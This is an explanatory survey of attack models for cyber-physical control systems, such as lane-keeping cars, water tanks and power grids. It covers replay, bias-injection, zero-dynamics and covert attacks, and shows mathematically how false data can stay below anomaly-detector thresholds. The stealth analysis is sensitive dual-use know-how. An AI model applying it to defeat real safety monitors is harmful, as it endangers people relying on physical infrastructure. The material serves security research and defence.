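# Cyber-physical attack models and their application to systems with learned perception and control

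## What is a cyber-physical system, and which parts of it can be learned?

A cyber-physical system (CPS) uses computers to measure and control a physical process through a feedback loop. Sensors measure the process, software turns the readings into a command, a motor or valve carries out the command, and the sensors then measure the result. Power grids, sewage works, chemical plants, pacemakers and modern cars all work this way. Feedback control is much older than the computer, and Cardenas (2021), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, cites the steam governor of 1788 as an example. Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term "cyber-physical system" in 2006 for a research programme that looked for engineering principles common to water, transport, energy and other industries. No definition is generally accepted, but Humayed, Lin and colleagues (2017), in a survey also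 titled *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, define them as "systems used to monitor and control the physical world".

Because a CPS acts on the world, an attack on its computers can do physical damage. In 2000, a contractor who wanted a permanent job maintaining the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, Queensland, used commercially available radios and stolen control software to make his laptop impersonate a pumping station. Cardenas reports that he released more than 750,000 gallons of untreated sewage into parks, rivers and hotel grounds over three months.

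Security researchers commonly classify attacks on cyber-physical systems (CPSs) by where they enter the control loop: at the sensors, the controller, the actuators or the timing. This scheme was developed for loops whose behaviour engineers could describe with equations. Many newer loops include a neural network, which learns its behaviour from data. A CPS with at least one trained component in its perception, planning or control is called a learning-enabled system.

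### A car that keeps its lane

A car can stay in its lane on a motorway with the help of a forward camera, a LiDAR (a sensor that measures distances with reflected laser light) and motion sensors that measure turning and acceleration. Control engineers call the physical process under control the *plant*, which in this example is the car moving along the road. The plant's *state* is the set of variables that determine how it will evolve. Four are enough for lane keeping: the car's sideways distance from the lane centre (its offset), the angle between the car and the lane (its heading), and the rates at which those two are changing. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026) uses these four variables as its state.

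No single sensor measures all four numbers cleanly, so software called an *estimator* combines their readings into a best guess of the state. The *controller* turns that guess into a command, here a steering angle. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022) names two common kinds. A proportional-integral-derivative controller steers according to the current error, the error accumulated over time and the error's rate of change. Model predictive control uses a model of the car to plan several steps ahead, applies the first command, then plans again from the new position. *Actuators*, such as the steering motor, turn the command into motion.

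All these parts exchange messages over a *network*. Humayed and colleagues put the number of networked computers in a car at 50 to 70. Most cars link these computers by a controller area network, or CAN bus, and some also have a faster network for functions where a late message is dangerous. The software uses a *clock* to work out when each reading was taken. This is hard because sensors run at different rates. On the small robot car in *An Optimized Density-Based Lane Keeping System for A Cost-Efficient Autonomous Vehicle Platform* (2025), for example, the motion sensor that supplies the heading runs at a different rate from the camera. If a car is moving at 30 metres per second, a position reading that arrives a tenth of a second late is off by three metres, even if it was accurate when taken.

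*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) describes how these parts then worked together in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. A neural network detected the lane lines, model predictive control calculated the steering angle, and a third module sent steering changes over the CAN bus 100 times a second.

### The same loop in equations

Digital controllers work in steps, numbered k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The standard model of the plant and its sensors, which most of the security theory also assumes, has two lines:

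x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k)

y(k) = Cx(k) + v(k)

In the upper line, x(k) is the state at step k and u(k) is the command. The matrix A describes how the plant's state would change from one step to the next without a command, and the matrix B describes the command's effect. The process noise w(k) accounts for influences missing from the model, such as a gust of wind, and for errors such as an inaccuracy in A. In the lower line, y(k) is the list of measurements, the matrix C describes how they depend on the state, and v(k) is the measurement noise.

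For the lane-keeping car, x has four entries, u has one (the steering angle) and y has two (the offset and the heading). C simply selects those two entries from x. A motion sensor that measures the rate of turning would add a third row to C. One entry of A can be worked out by hand. At 30 metres per second, a heading error of one degree carries the car sideways at about half a metre per second, so the offset grows by 2.6 centimetres between frames of a camera that takes 20 a second.

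The equations are linear, but real cars are only approximately so. *Tube-Based Robust Control Strategy for Vision-Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) derives its version from a "bicycle" model, which merges each pair of wheels into one, and assumes that a tyre's sideways force grows in proportion to its slip angle. That assumption works well for gentle steering but not for a skid. The paper's model also has to include the road's curvature, which the two-line version would treat as part of w(k).

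The estimator runs a copy of this model alongside the real car. In the form that Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, give (here without a weighting matrix that they add), it is

r(k) = y(k) − Cx̂(k)

x̂(k+1) = Ax̂(k) + Bu(k) + Kr(k)

where x̂(k), read "x-hat", is the estimated state. The term Cx̂(k) is the measurement that the model predicts for step k, and r(k), the difference between the actual measurement and the prediction, is the *residual*. If the model predicts an offset of 10 centimetres and the camera data yield 14, the residual is 4 centimetres. The matrix K, the gain, sets how far that surprise moves the estimate: a large gain follows the sensors, a small one follows the model. The Kalman filter, the estimator in Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, picks the gain that makes the expected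 squared error smallest for given levels of noise.

Residuals can also help detect faults and attacks. Noise alone makes them scatter around zero, so a persistent or large departure suggests that something is wrong, and an *anomaly detector* raises an alarm when they leave their normal range. This check is partly effective because physics constrains how measurements respond to commands. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, give the example of a water tank whose level should rise after the intake valve opens. If it does not, the controller, valve or sensor is faulty or compromised. Likewise, when a car steers left, its sensors should register a left turn.

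### Where learning enters

Engineers have long fitted parts of the loop to data. They often estimate the matrices A, B and C from recorded commands and measurements, which is called system identification. A person can still inspect these matrices and prove their stability. Neural networks are used in three other places in the loop, and in each they replace something that a person used to write.

**Learned perception** displaces the measurement equation. A camera's output is an image of perhaps a million pixels, and nobody can write down a matrix C that relates pixels to the car's offset. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, therefore describe the camera by an unknown function G that produces an image z from the state, z = G(x), and the trained network by a function P that goes the other way:

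P(z) = C_P x + v_P(x)

Here C_P selects the part of the state that the image reveals, and v_P is the network's error. The equation has the same form as the old one, but the error now depends on the state. It is small where the training data were dense and may be any size elsewhere. Khazraei and colleagues assume that it stays below a bound γ within a certain distance of normal operation, but they assume no bound beyond that. For the car, normal operation means driving near the lane centre. Everything downstream of the network can stay conventional. Engineers call this design *modular*. OpenPilot used it in 2020, and so does the 2026 lane-keeping framework, in which a network estimates offset and heading from a single camera.

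A **learned policy** is a trained model that replaces the tuned controller and maps observations to actions. The design is called *end-to-end* when the policy's inputs include raw images, as when it maps pixels to a steering angle. The policy can be trained by imitation learning, in which it copies the commands of a good driver or controller, or by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. The control loop keeps its mathematical form. Because the image is a function of the state, Khazraei and colleagues can combine camera and policy and write the next state as a function of the present state plus noise. They can then apply a standard test from control theory, which is whether the car returns to the lane centre after a disturbance. In a modular system, a detector can compare the computed lane position, in metres, with the motion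 sensors. An end-to-end system produces no readable lane position, so the detector needs its own estimator.

A **vision-language-action model** takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and produces motion. It replaces the human-written plan of older robots, which took their sequence of tasks from fixed rules, such as a table prescribing a response to each situation. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, name the robot models RT-2 and OpenVLA as examples. The equivalent in the car would be a system that obeys "pull in behind the white van" even though no programmer had planned for vans. Designs differ in how much of the loop the model takes over, and in some a language model only sets the goals while a separate control layer computes the motor commands. In either case, the instruction is a new kind of input that the two-line model has no symbol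 for.

Ma and colleagues divide this history into four stages: rule-based systems in the 1980s and 1990s, learned components inside engineered systems from the 1990s, learned policies from the 2010s, and agents built on large language and multimodal models in the 2020s. As they note, the development is cumulative, so a robot that takes spoken orders still has motors, a clock and a control loop.

### Threat models, and what feedback changes

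Whether a system is secure depends on the attacker. A *threat model* specifies the attacker's goal, what they know, what they can read or alter, and what constraints they face. For the lane-keeping car, a threat model might describe an attacker who wants the car to leave its lane and knows which lane-detection network it runs. This attacker can alter the appearance of a stretch of road but cannot reach the car's internal network (the CAN bus), and must avoid setting off an alarm. Access to the CAN bus would create a different security problem for the same car.

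*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) formalized this with three dimensions. Model knowledge is what the attacker knows beforehand about the plant, the controller and the detector. Disclosure resources are the channels the attacker can read during the attack, and disruption resources are the channels it can alter. An attack is a rule that computes the next falsification from prior knowledge and the data read so far. Eavesdropping requires only disclosure resources and does not by itself affect the physical process.

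Much of the theory assumes an attacker who knows every matrix, the detector and its alarm threshold. Anand and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic but defend it as a worst-case benchmark. They also make the common assumption that the attacker can falsify sensor data or actuator data, but not both at once. Urbina and colleagues recommend that papers also state a trust model, which lists the components that must be uncompromised for detection to work. Papers that call a detector effective often assume, without saying so, that nobody can tamper with a particular sensor.

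Conventional computer security protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. A control system needs the same protection, but falsified data in it can also change how the physical system moves. Suppose a car is on a straight road and the estimate places it 30 centimetres to the left of its true position. The controller steers right, so at the next step the car has moved and the camera records a different view of the road. If the error lasts, the controller keeps correcting until the *estimated* offset is zero, which leaves the car 30 centimetres right of centre while its own data show it centred. If the error disappears after one frame, the same feedback brings the car back to the centre.

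Feedback corrects brief errors but turns lasting ones into motion. An attacker who wants a large deviation usually has to sustain the falsification while the system's motion changes what its sensors measure. *Dirty Road Can Attack* describes this problem in OpenPilot, which limited how much the steering could change in each control step. One misread frame could otherwise have commanded a steering angle as extreme as 90 degrees. Because of the limit, the attack had to succeed over many frames, and the content of each frame depended on how far the car had already swerved.

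Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues demonstrated the same mechanism with real chemicals in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016). They used a room-sized water treatment testbed whose controller starts an acid pump when the reported pH rises above 7.05 and stops it when the pH falls below 6.95. When they fed the controller a false high reading, the pump kept running and the water became dangerously acidic. Both detectors they tried caught this crude attack. They argue more broadly that an attack on information mostly succeeds or fails, whereas someone attacking a control loop can adjust the amount of damage and keep the false data at each step small enough to stay within the expected behaviour.

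The usual security and safety measures therefore protect cyber-physical systems only partly. Encryption and authentication protect messages in transit, but they take time, and Anand and colleagues point out that the added delay can destabilise a control loop. These protections also do not help when a sensor's reading is wrong before it is sent, as when sound waves disturb a drone's gyroscope. Safety engineering adds backup components, fault detectors and controllers designed for bad weather, but Cardenas argues that these generally assume failures are independent and unintentional. An attacker who controls two sensors can make both err in the same direction at the same moment, which rarely happens by accident.

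## How does the classical framework classify attacks?

Control-security researchers classify attacks by entry point (sensors, controller, actuators or timing) and by the resources the attacker needs. An engineer can use the entry point to identify which component to protect, and the resources to estimate roughly how hard the attack would be to carry out.

### Entry points

Feedback control relies on several assumptions about the loop. Ma and colleagues identify which of these an attack violates at each entry point.

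A *sensor attack* breaks the assumption that measurements accurately reflect the physical state. For example, counterfeit satellite signals can lead a drone off its route even though every computer on board is working correctly.

A *control attack* changes the controller's logic, parameters or goals. Engineers prove that a loop is stable for a particular controller and for disturbances below a particular size, so the proof no longer applies if an attacker changes the parameters. Ma and colleagues also count disturbances above that size as control attacks. For example, shaking a drone at its resonant frequency can make it lose control even if its software is intact.

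An *actuator attack* breaks the assumption that the plant receives the action the controller commanded. In the lane-keeping car, forged messages on the CAN bus could turn the wheels left while the controller commands the car to go straight. Filtering can reduce the effect of a false measurement, but a false steering command may cause a collision before the rest of the loop responds.

A *timing attack* breaks the assumption that messages arrive promptly and in order, even though every value in them can be correct. For example, a steering correction that arrives half a second late may address an error the car no longer has, and repeated late corrections can make the car weave more and more widely.

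In practice the classes overlap. Ma and colleagues discuss Mo and Sinopoli's false data injection under control-loop attacks, apparently because feedback amplifies the damage, even though the false data enter through the sensors.

Cardenas lists eight points at which someone can attack a CPS, which makes a useful check on the four classes. A compromised sensor and a compromised actuator each clearly fit a class. Control attacks include a compromised controller and a compromised supervisory computer that sends the controller malicious settings. Three other points involve delayed or blocked messages from the sensors to the controller, from the controller to the actuators, and between the controller and its supervisor. These fit under timing if a blocked message counts as infinitely late.

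The framework has no class for the remaining point, a physical attack on the plant itself. Someone who siphons water out of a tank has not touched the sensors, controller, actuators or timing. This gap matters because physical attacks combine well with the others. Teixeira and colleagues cite an experiment on an irrigation system in which the attackers pumped out water while corrupting the measurements of the water level.

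### From separate attacks to a common model

Cárdenas, Amin and Sastry began the theory with *Research Challenges for the Security of Control Systems* (2008), in which they asked what was new about securing control systems and proposed a mathematical framework for detecting and surviving attacks. Over the next few years, researchers mostly studied one kind of attack at a time. Mo and Sinopoli analysed replay attacks in 2009. Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues simulated several attacks on a model chemical plant in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (2011), and cited the Stuxnet worm as evidence that capable attackers existed. Also in 2011, Smith described the covert attack, and Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo worked out which attacks are undetectable when the attacker knows the full state but can compromise only some sensors and actuators.

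These papers assumed attackers with very different abilities, which made their results hard to compare. Teixeira and colleagues made them comparable by using knowledge, disclosure and disruption as the three axes of a single attack space. They observed that most earlier work assumed an attacker with a great deal of all three, and that no one had studied large parts of the space.

Their model of falsified data adds one term to each channel of the loop:

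ũ(k) = u(k) + Γ_u b_u(k)

ỹ(k) = y(k) + Γ_y b_y(k)

Here ũ(k) is the command reaching the plant, and ỹ(k) is the measurement the controller receives. The signals b_u and b_y are the false data. The binary matrices Γ_u and Γ_y mark the channels the attacker can alter.

These equations combine the two classifications. The matrices specify the entry points, and the attacker chooses b_u and b_y based on what the attacker knows and reads. Two attackers with the same access to the same steering motor can therefore pose very different threats. The model also has a term for physical interference with the plant, which the four classes leave out. Engineers had long used this term for faults. The model has no term for a rewritten controller, so a control attack appears only indirectly, through the false commands it produces.

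Teixeira and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to drive the plant out of a safe set of states, such as the set in which no tank is empty or overflowing. Their attacker is stealthy as long as the residual stays below the alarm threshold.

### How the five main attacks work

In a **denial-of-service attack**, the attacker stops messages from arriving. Many controllers respond by reusing the last value they received, so blocking a sensor has the same effect as freezing its reading. Missing messages are easy to notice, but an operator may blame a poor network. The harm depends on the plant. Teixeira and colleagues cite a theorem that, when messages are lost at random, the loop remains stable at any loss rate below 100 per cent if the plant and controller do not diverge without new measurements.

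In a **replay attack**, the attacker records sensor data during normal operation and later feeds the recording to the controller in place of the live data. The replay mainly hides something else the attacker does while the recording runs, which is usually what causes the damage. An attacker who can replay every sensor doesn't need a model of the plant. If the attacker can replay only some of the sensors, they have to know enough about the plant to choose a physical action that only those sensors would register.

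**Bias injection** adds a constant error to some measurements or commands. A sudden jump could raise an alarm, so the attacker introduces the error slowly. To find the most damaging bias a, the attacker needs only two facts about the system's long-run response: how far the bias eventually moves the state, G_x a, and how much it eventually changes the residual, G_r a. The attacker then solves

maximise ‖G_x a‖ subject to ‖G_r a‖ ≤ δ

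where δ is the room that the alarm threshold leaves above normal noise. If λ is the largest possible value of ‖G_x a‖² / ‖G_r a‖², the greatest displacement is √λ × δ. Halving the room under the threshold therefore halves the worst damage, at the price of more false alarms. If some bias moves the state without changing the residual at all, the linear model sets no limit to the damage.

A **zero-dynamics attack** uses false commands whose effects on the measurements cancel out. Suppose that a single gauge reads the total amount of water in two tanks. An attacker who pumps water from one tank into the other leaves the reading unchanged until a tank runs dry or overflows. Some plants have a less obvious motion of this kind, which an attacker can excite with the sequence

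a(k) = g νᵏ

The vector g divides the false command among the actuators. The number ν is a *zero* of the plant, determined by the matrices A, B and C. The attack fades if |ν| is less than 1 and grows at every step if |ν| is greater than 1. With ν = 1.1, the hidden motion doubles about every seven steps and is more than a hundred times its original size after fifty. The measurements do not change, so the attacker needs no knowledge of the controller or the detector. However, the cancellation is exact only from a particular starting state, and an attack that starts elsewhere leaves a trace in the residual.

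A **covert attack** falsifies commands and measurements together. The attacker adds a signal a_u to the commands, uses a model of the plant to calculate its effect on the measurements, and subtracts that effect before the controller receives them. In the lane-keeping car, this would mean steering left while removing the resulting drift from the reported offset and heading. If G stands for the plant's true response and Ĝ for the attacker's model of it, the error left in the measurements is

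(G − Ĝ) a_u

An attacker with a perfect model of the system leaves no trace, and Anand and colleagues note that the damage then has no upper bound. Errors in the model leave a trace that grows with the size of the attack.

The table gives the resources that Teixeira and colleagues assign to each attack.

| Attack | Must know | Must read | Must alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Nothing | Nothing | Availability of some channels |
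| Replay | Nothing, if it covers all sensors | The channels to be replayed | The same channels, and often the plant itself |
| Bias injection | Long-run response of state and residual | Nothing | Some sensors, actuators or both |
| Zero-dynamics | Exact plant model | Nothing | The actuators |
| Covert | Plant, controller and detector | Sensor and actuator data | All sensors and actuators |

The entry for the covert attack may be too strict. The subtraction uses only the plant model, and Anand and colleagues describe the attack without requiring knowledge of the controller or detector.

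*Application of the unified control and detection framework* (2021) groups replay, zero-dynamics and covert attacks as attacks that a standard residual-based detector cannot catch. The next section covers the theory of undetectable attacks, which gives the exact conditions.

### The quadruple-tank experiment

Teixeira and colleagues staged four of the five attacks (all but the covert attack) on a laboratory process with four water tanks and two pumps. Each upper tank drains into a lower one, so a change in one pump affects the water level in several tanks. A remote computer ran the controller and a detector that used a Kalman filter, and exchanged data with the tanks over a wireless network.

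The denial-of-service attack blocked about nine in ten messages from both sensors. The residual rose but stayed below the threshold, and the water levels hardly changed. The process was holding a constant level at the time, so old readings were still nearly correct. The attack could have had a worse effect on a plant during a manoeuvre.

In the replay experiment, the attacker wanted to steal water from an upper tank. They started replaying old data from one sensor, opened the tank's tap about ten seconds later and emptied the tank. The replay continued for about 100 seconds after the tap closed, until the process returned to normal levels, and the detector raised no alarm.

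The zero-dynamics attack sent false commands to both pumps, with the tanks arranged so that the plant had a zero larger than 1. One tank was empty after about 25 seconds. Soon afterwards a pump reached its physical limit and could no longer follow the attack sequence, so the cancellation failed and the residual quickly exceeded the threshold. This correctly triggered the alarm, but only after the tank had emptied. The researchers note that oversized pumps would have made the attack worse, because it could have continued for longer before reaching a limit.

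In the bias injection, the attacker slowly corrupted one pump and one sensor. A tank overflowed after about 155 seconds, the attacker withdrew the bias, and the process recovered. The residual stayed within its normal bounds throughout.

The attack that required an exact model was the only one to set off the alarm. The bias injection caused damage undetected and required much less knowledge, but it was about six times slower and ran on a different arrangement of the tanks, so the two results are not directly comparable. The paper shows one run of each attack, and the researchers chose the margin below the alarm threshold for illustration. A stricter threshold might have caught more. The experiment is good evidence that these attacks are feasible on real equipment, but it does not provide detection rates.

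### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It targeted the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that controlled the centrifuges' motors. According to Cardenas, the worm intercepted requests to read and write blocks of the controller's program and data, so it could change both what the controller received and what it sent back. The best-known variant sent the motors wrong rotation speeds. The centrifuges broke down, and the plant had to keep replacing them, which slowed uranium enrichment.

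Stuxnet was primarily a control attack when classified by entry point. The motors executed their commands correctly, but the commands came from altered logic. The worm also deceived the people supervising the process, and Teixeira and colleagues identify one of its modes of operation as a replay attack that masked physical damage with recorded data. Cardenas's list of attack points does not quite cover this deception. It includes delayed or blocked communication with the supervisor and malicious settings sent from the supervisor to the controller, but not false reports sent from the controller to the supervisor.

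Stuxnet ranks high on all three axes. It could record and alter data, and its complexity suggests that its developers knew a good deal about both the centrifuges and the computers. They needed that knowledge to choose speeds that would wreck the centrifuges, but not to replay the recorded data.

The case also exposes a weakness in the formal model. Teixeira and colleagues place the anomaly detector beside the controller and assume that both work as designed, with false data arriving only over the network. An attacker who has rewritten the controller may also be able to tamper with a detector on the same machine. The attacker then no longer has to keep the residual small, so the stealthiness calculations are of little use.

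### What later work added

Later researchers have mostly refined the account of what an attacker knows. *Intelligent Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes covert attacks in which the attacker learns a model of the plant from the system's own data, by system identification, a step that Smith's covert attack did not include. Neural networks extend the method to nonlinear plants. An attacker who can read the data for long enough may therefore be able to gain model knowledge from it, so the disclosure and model knowledge axes are not independent.

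An attacker who knows the system's equations may still not know its current state. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) compares an attacker who knows the state and the commands exactly with one who has to estimate the state and cannot read the commands. The weaker attacker may base the estimate on the system's own measurements or on separate sensors. For instance, an attacker who follows the lane-keeping car and films it can learn its position without reading any of its data. The original disclosure axis covers only the system's own channels, so it would leave out what this attacker learns by filming.

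In *A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lanotte, Merro and colleagues (2019) define a class of attacks by which devices the attacker can tamper with and when tampering is possible. Timing matters because the same false reading may do little while a temperature is moderate and a lot when it is near its peak. Duration matters too, because a chemical reactor may rupture within minutes, while burning out a motor takes hours and destroying centrifuges takes days. Lanotte and colleagues prove that a system which tolerates the most powerful attack in a class also tolerates every other attack in it. An engineer can then check only that worst case, provided that the attacker has no access outside the stated devices and times.

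The most substantial addition is a way of measuring risk when neither the attacker nor the operator knows the plant exactly. Most papers assume that both do. Anand and colleagues consider all four combinations of perfect and imperfect knowledge, and regard the case where both are uncertain as the realistic one. Their example is an electric motor whose speed of response is known only approximately. The damage a stealthy attack could do differs from one possible motor to another, so the operator has a range of losses to summarise.

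Suppose there are ten equally likely motors, with losses of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The expected loss is 5.5 and the worst case is 10. The *value at risk* at the 20 per cent level is the smallest figure that the loss has at least an 80 per cent chance of not exceeding, here 8. The *conditional value at risk* is the average of all losses at or above that figure, here 9. Two systems with the same expected loss can differ widely on the last two measures, and the operator has to decide which measure matters.

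An uncertain attacker has a harder problem, because a single attack has to work on a plant that the attacker cannot identify. Anand and colleagues represent this with

X(P, a) = J(P, a) if the detector stays silent, and 0 otherwise

where J(P, a) is the damage that attack a does to plant P. The attacker chooses a to make the chosen risk measure of X as large as possible over all the plants that might be the real one. Much then depends on the operator. An operator who knows the plant exactly can spot an attack that the attacker designed around a slightly wrong model, so the attacker has to stay stealthy on every plausible plant. An operator who is also uncertain may take the same discrepancy for an ordinary modelling error.

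Anand and colleagues use the resources an attack needs as a rough guide to its likelihood in this calculation, assuming that an attack is more probable if it requires fewer compromised sensors and actuators. This is a sensible first approximation, but it treats every channel as equally hard to compromise, and an attacker may find it easier to compromise ten badly protected sensors than one well-protected sensor.

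The classical framework does not cover how attackers reach the control loop. Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2024), in *Security Modelling for Cyber-Physical Systems*, reviewed 15 studies selected from 428 and concluded that existing security models are too simple for real intrusions, in which several attackers may work along several paths and change their methods over time. They describe a six-month intrusion, adapted from one author's professional experience, in which one attacker broke into an organisation's office network and got malware onto an isolated control network through an engineer's USB stick. A second attacker wrote the malware, which first gathered information about the control system and later manipulated its field equipment. The whole intrusion would be a single point on the framework's three axes, representing only what the attackers could know, read and alter once inside.

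## When can an attack on a conventional control loop go undetected?

Three of the four attacks on the water tanks raised no alarm. An anomaly detector can only test whether the residual is larger than noise would make it, so an attack goes undetected if it leaves the residual unchanged or changes it too little to distinguish from noise. How far such an attack can move the system depends mostly on the plant, particularly on how it behaves without control.

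### How a detector scores the residual

A standard test, the *chi-squared detector*, reduces the residual r to a single number:

g = rᵀS⁻¹r

The matrix S is the covariance of the residual in normal operation, which describes how much each entry varies and how much the entries vary together. With a single sensor, g is the squared residual divided by the residual's normal variance. If the lane-keeping car's camera residual normally has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, a residual of 4 centimetres gives g = 4. In normal operation, the average of g equals the number of sensors. The detector raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold.

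Noise occasionally exceeds any threshold, so operators usually choose an acceptable rate of false alarms and derive the threshold from it. For one sensor with normally distributed noise, a threshold of 3.84 causes a false alarm on 5 per cent of checks. A car that checks its camera 20 times a second would then get a false alarm about once a second. To get only one a day, it needs a threshold of about 25. Residuals smaller than five standard deviations then raise no alarm, so an attacker can cause larger residuals without being detected. This calculation assumes that the noise is normal, but real sensors often produce more extreme values. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) therefore sets the threshold from recorded attack-free data.

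A detector that scores each residual separately tends to miss small errors that persist. Cumulative tests add the residuals up. The best known, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running total

s(k+1) = max(0, s(k) + r(k) − b)

and raises an alarm when s passes a threshold. A second total does the same for negative residuals. The allowance b keeps noise from building up, because the total tends to fall back to zero unless the residual averages more than b. A small b catches smaller shifts, but the detector then needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms, and so takes longer to react. Other detectors that Anand and colleagues list average the residuals over a moving window, or compare the whole distribution of recent residuals with the normal one.

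One of these tests may detect an attack that another misses. The usual definition of stealth, that the detector in use raises no alarm, simplifies calculation but ties each result to that detector. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) instead defines stealth without restricting which test the defender may use, so the operator cannot expect a better detector to expose an attack that meets this definition.

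### False data that agree with each other

The simplest undetectable attack comes from electric power grids. A control centre estimates the state of the grid from meter readings z, using the model z = Hx + e, where x is the state, e is the meter error and the matrix H depends on the grid's layout and power lines. It uses weighted least squares to find the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings. The model is static, meaning that each estimate uses one set of readings and no prediction from earlier data.

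Power engineers already had methods for finding faulty meters, including groups of meters whose errors were correlated. All the methods relied on bad readings making the residual z − Hx̂ large. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that they need not. If an attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, for any vector c, the estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

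(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual is the same as it was before the attack, so if the genuine readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however strict the threshold and however large c is.

Suppose two power lines carry 3 and 4 megawatts to a junction, where a third meter reads the total, 7. If an attacker changes only the first reading, from 3 to 5, the readings no longer add up. If the attacker also changes the total to 9, the three readings agree again, and the estimate for the first line is wrong by 2 megawatts. Accurate meters would give these same readings if the grid were in a different state, so comparing the readings cannot reveal the attack.

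The attacker therefore needs access to enough meters to keep the readings consistent with one another. With m meters and n state variables, Liu and colleagues prove that any set of more than m − n meters is enough. In the example, m − n is 1, so any two of the three meters will do. Attacks on real grids often require far fewer, because each meter's reading depends on only a few state variables. In simulations on a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker who wanted to introduce a chosen error into one state variable needed only 10 meters in most cases.

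Liu and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles to the attack. The attacker has to know the current layout of the grid, which changes with daily maintenance and unexpected outages and is normally available only at the control centre. Many of the meters are inside protected substations, and an experienced operator may notice something odd even if the software does not detect the attack. The proof also uses a linear approximation of power flow, which becomes inaccurate in large grids, so the attack may have less effect there.

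### What changes when the plant moves

The estimator in a control loop has a memory. It predicts each measurement from its previous estimate, so false data must agree with the past as well as with each other. As ud din and colleagues note, an offset c that leaves no trace at one step has to change at the next step just as the plant itself would:

c(k+1) = Ac(k)

c fades away if the plant is stable, meaning that it settles down without control, and grows by itself if the plant is unstable. The attacker cannot start with a large c, because the estimator's last prediction did not include it and the residual would jump. But on an unstable plant, a small start is enough. If A is the number 1.1, an offset that begins at a hundredth of the residual's standard deviation, too small to notice, grows to about 138 standard deviations after 100 steps.

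Mo and Sinopoli asked when an attacker who controls only some of the sensors can destabilise a system in this way without triggering the detector. They studied a linear plant with normally distributed noise, a Kalman filter and a controller designed to minimise an expected cost. *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2020) summarises their finding that the estimation error can grow without limit if and only if the plant is unstable and the compromised sensors register its unstable modes. A mode is a pattern of motion that keeps its shape while its size is multiplied by a fixed number λ at each step. It corresponds to an eigenvector of A, and it grows if |λ| is greater than 1.

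This summary omits a requirement implied by the equations, that the uncompromised sensors must not register the growing mode. Otherwise the error would soon appear in their residuals. A defender can therefore block the attack by protecting a set of sensors that together register every unstable mode, even if all the others remain exposed. On his web page for the paper, Mo says that the published proof of its second theorem is wrong but that the theorem is correct, and he links to a new sketch of the proof.

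*Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* proves that if a system is unstable without its controller, an attacker who can compromise the required sensors can cause an arbitrarily large error that even an optimal detector would miss. The proof assumes that the controller keeps the loop stable in normal operation, as any working controller does.

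### One small error in three plants

An example with one sensor and one state variable shows how much the plant matters. Suppose the residual normally has a variance of 1 and the estimator has a gain of 0.5, so the estimate moves halfway towards each new reading before the model carries it forward. (This corresponds to K = 0.5A in the estimator equation given earlier.) The attacker falsifies the readings so that the residual shifts by a constant 0.2.

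The attack barely affects the detector. The average of g rises from 1 to 1 + 0.2² = 1.04. With a threshold of 25 and 20 checks a second, the alarm rate rises from about 1 to about 1.5 a day.

Meanwhile the attack adds an error e to the estimate, which follows the rule

e(k+1) = Ae(k) − 0.5A(0.2)

This is the one-dimensional case of a theorem by ud din and colleagues. The error starts at zero, and its later size depends on A:

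| A | Plant without control | Hidden error after 10 steps | Hidden error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Returns to rest | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | Stays where it is | 1 | 5 |
| 1.1 | Runs away | 1.8 | 128 |

The controller keeps the *estimate* on target, so the hidden error displaces the plant. In the stable plant, the error levels off at 0.9 because each step removes a tenth of what has accumulated. When A is 1, none is removed and the error grows steadily without limit, so for this purpose the borderline case counts as unstable. When A is 1.1, the plant multiplies the old error while the attacker adds to it. The attacker has to keep enlarging the false part of each reading, because the genuine readings would reveal the growing displacement.

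A cumulative test does better than g here, but it may be too slow. A detector that knows the direction of the shift could add up the residuals. After 50 steps the total averages 10 instead of 0, with a standard deviation of about 7. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, this detector catches the attack about 41 per cent of the time, and no other test of those 50 residuals can do better at that rate. After 400 steps it catches the attack 99 per cent of the time. Adding up g instead of r would work less well, because squaring discards the sign. The attack would raise a 50-step total from 50 to only 52, with a standard deviation of 10.

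The attacker can respond by making the shift ten times smaller, and the cumulative test then needs a hundred times as many residuals for the same confidence. In the stable plant, this also makes the largest hidden error ten times smaller, at 0.09. In the plant with A = 1.1, the error still reaches 128 only 24 steps later than before, so it can grow large before the test has enough residuals to detect the attack.

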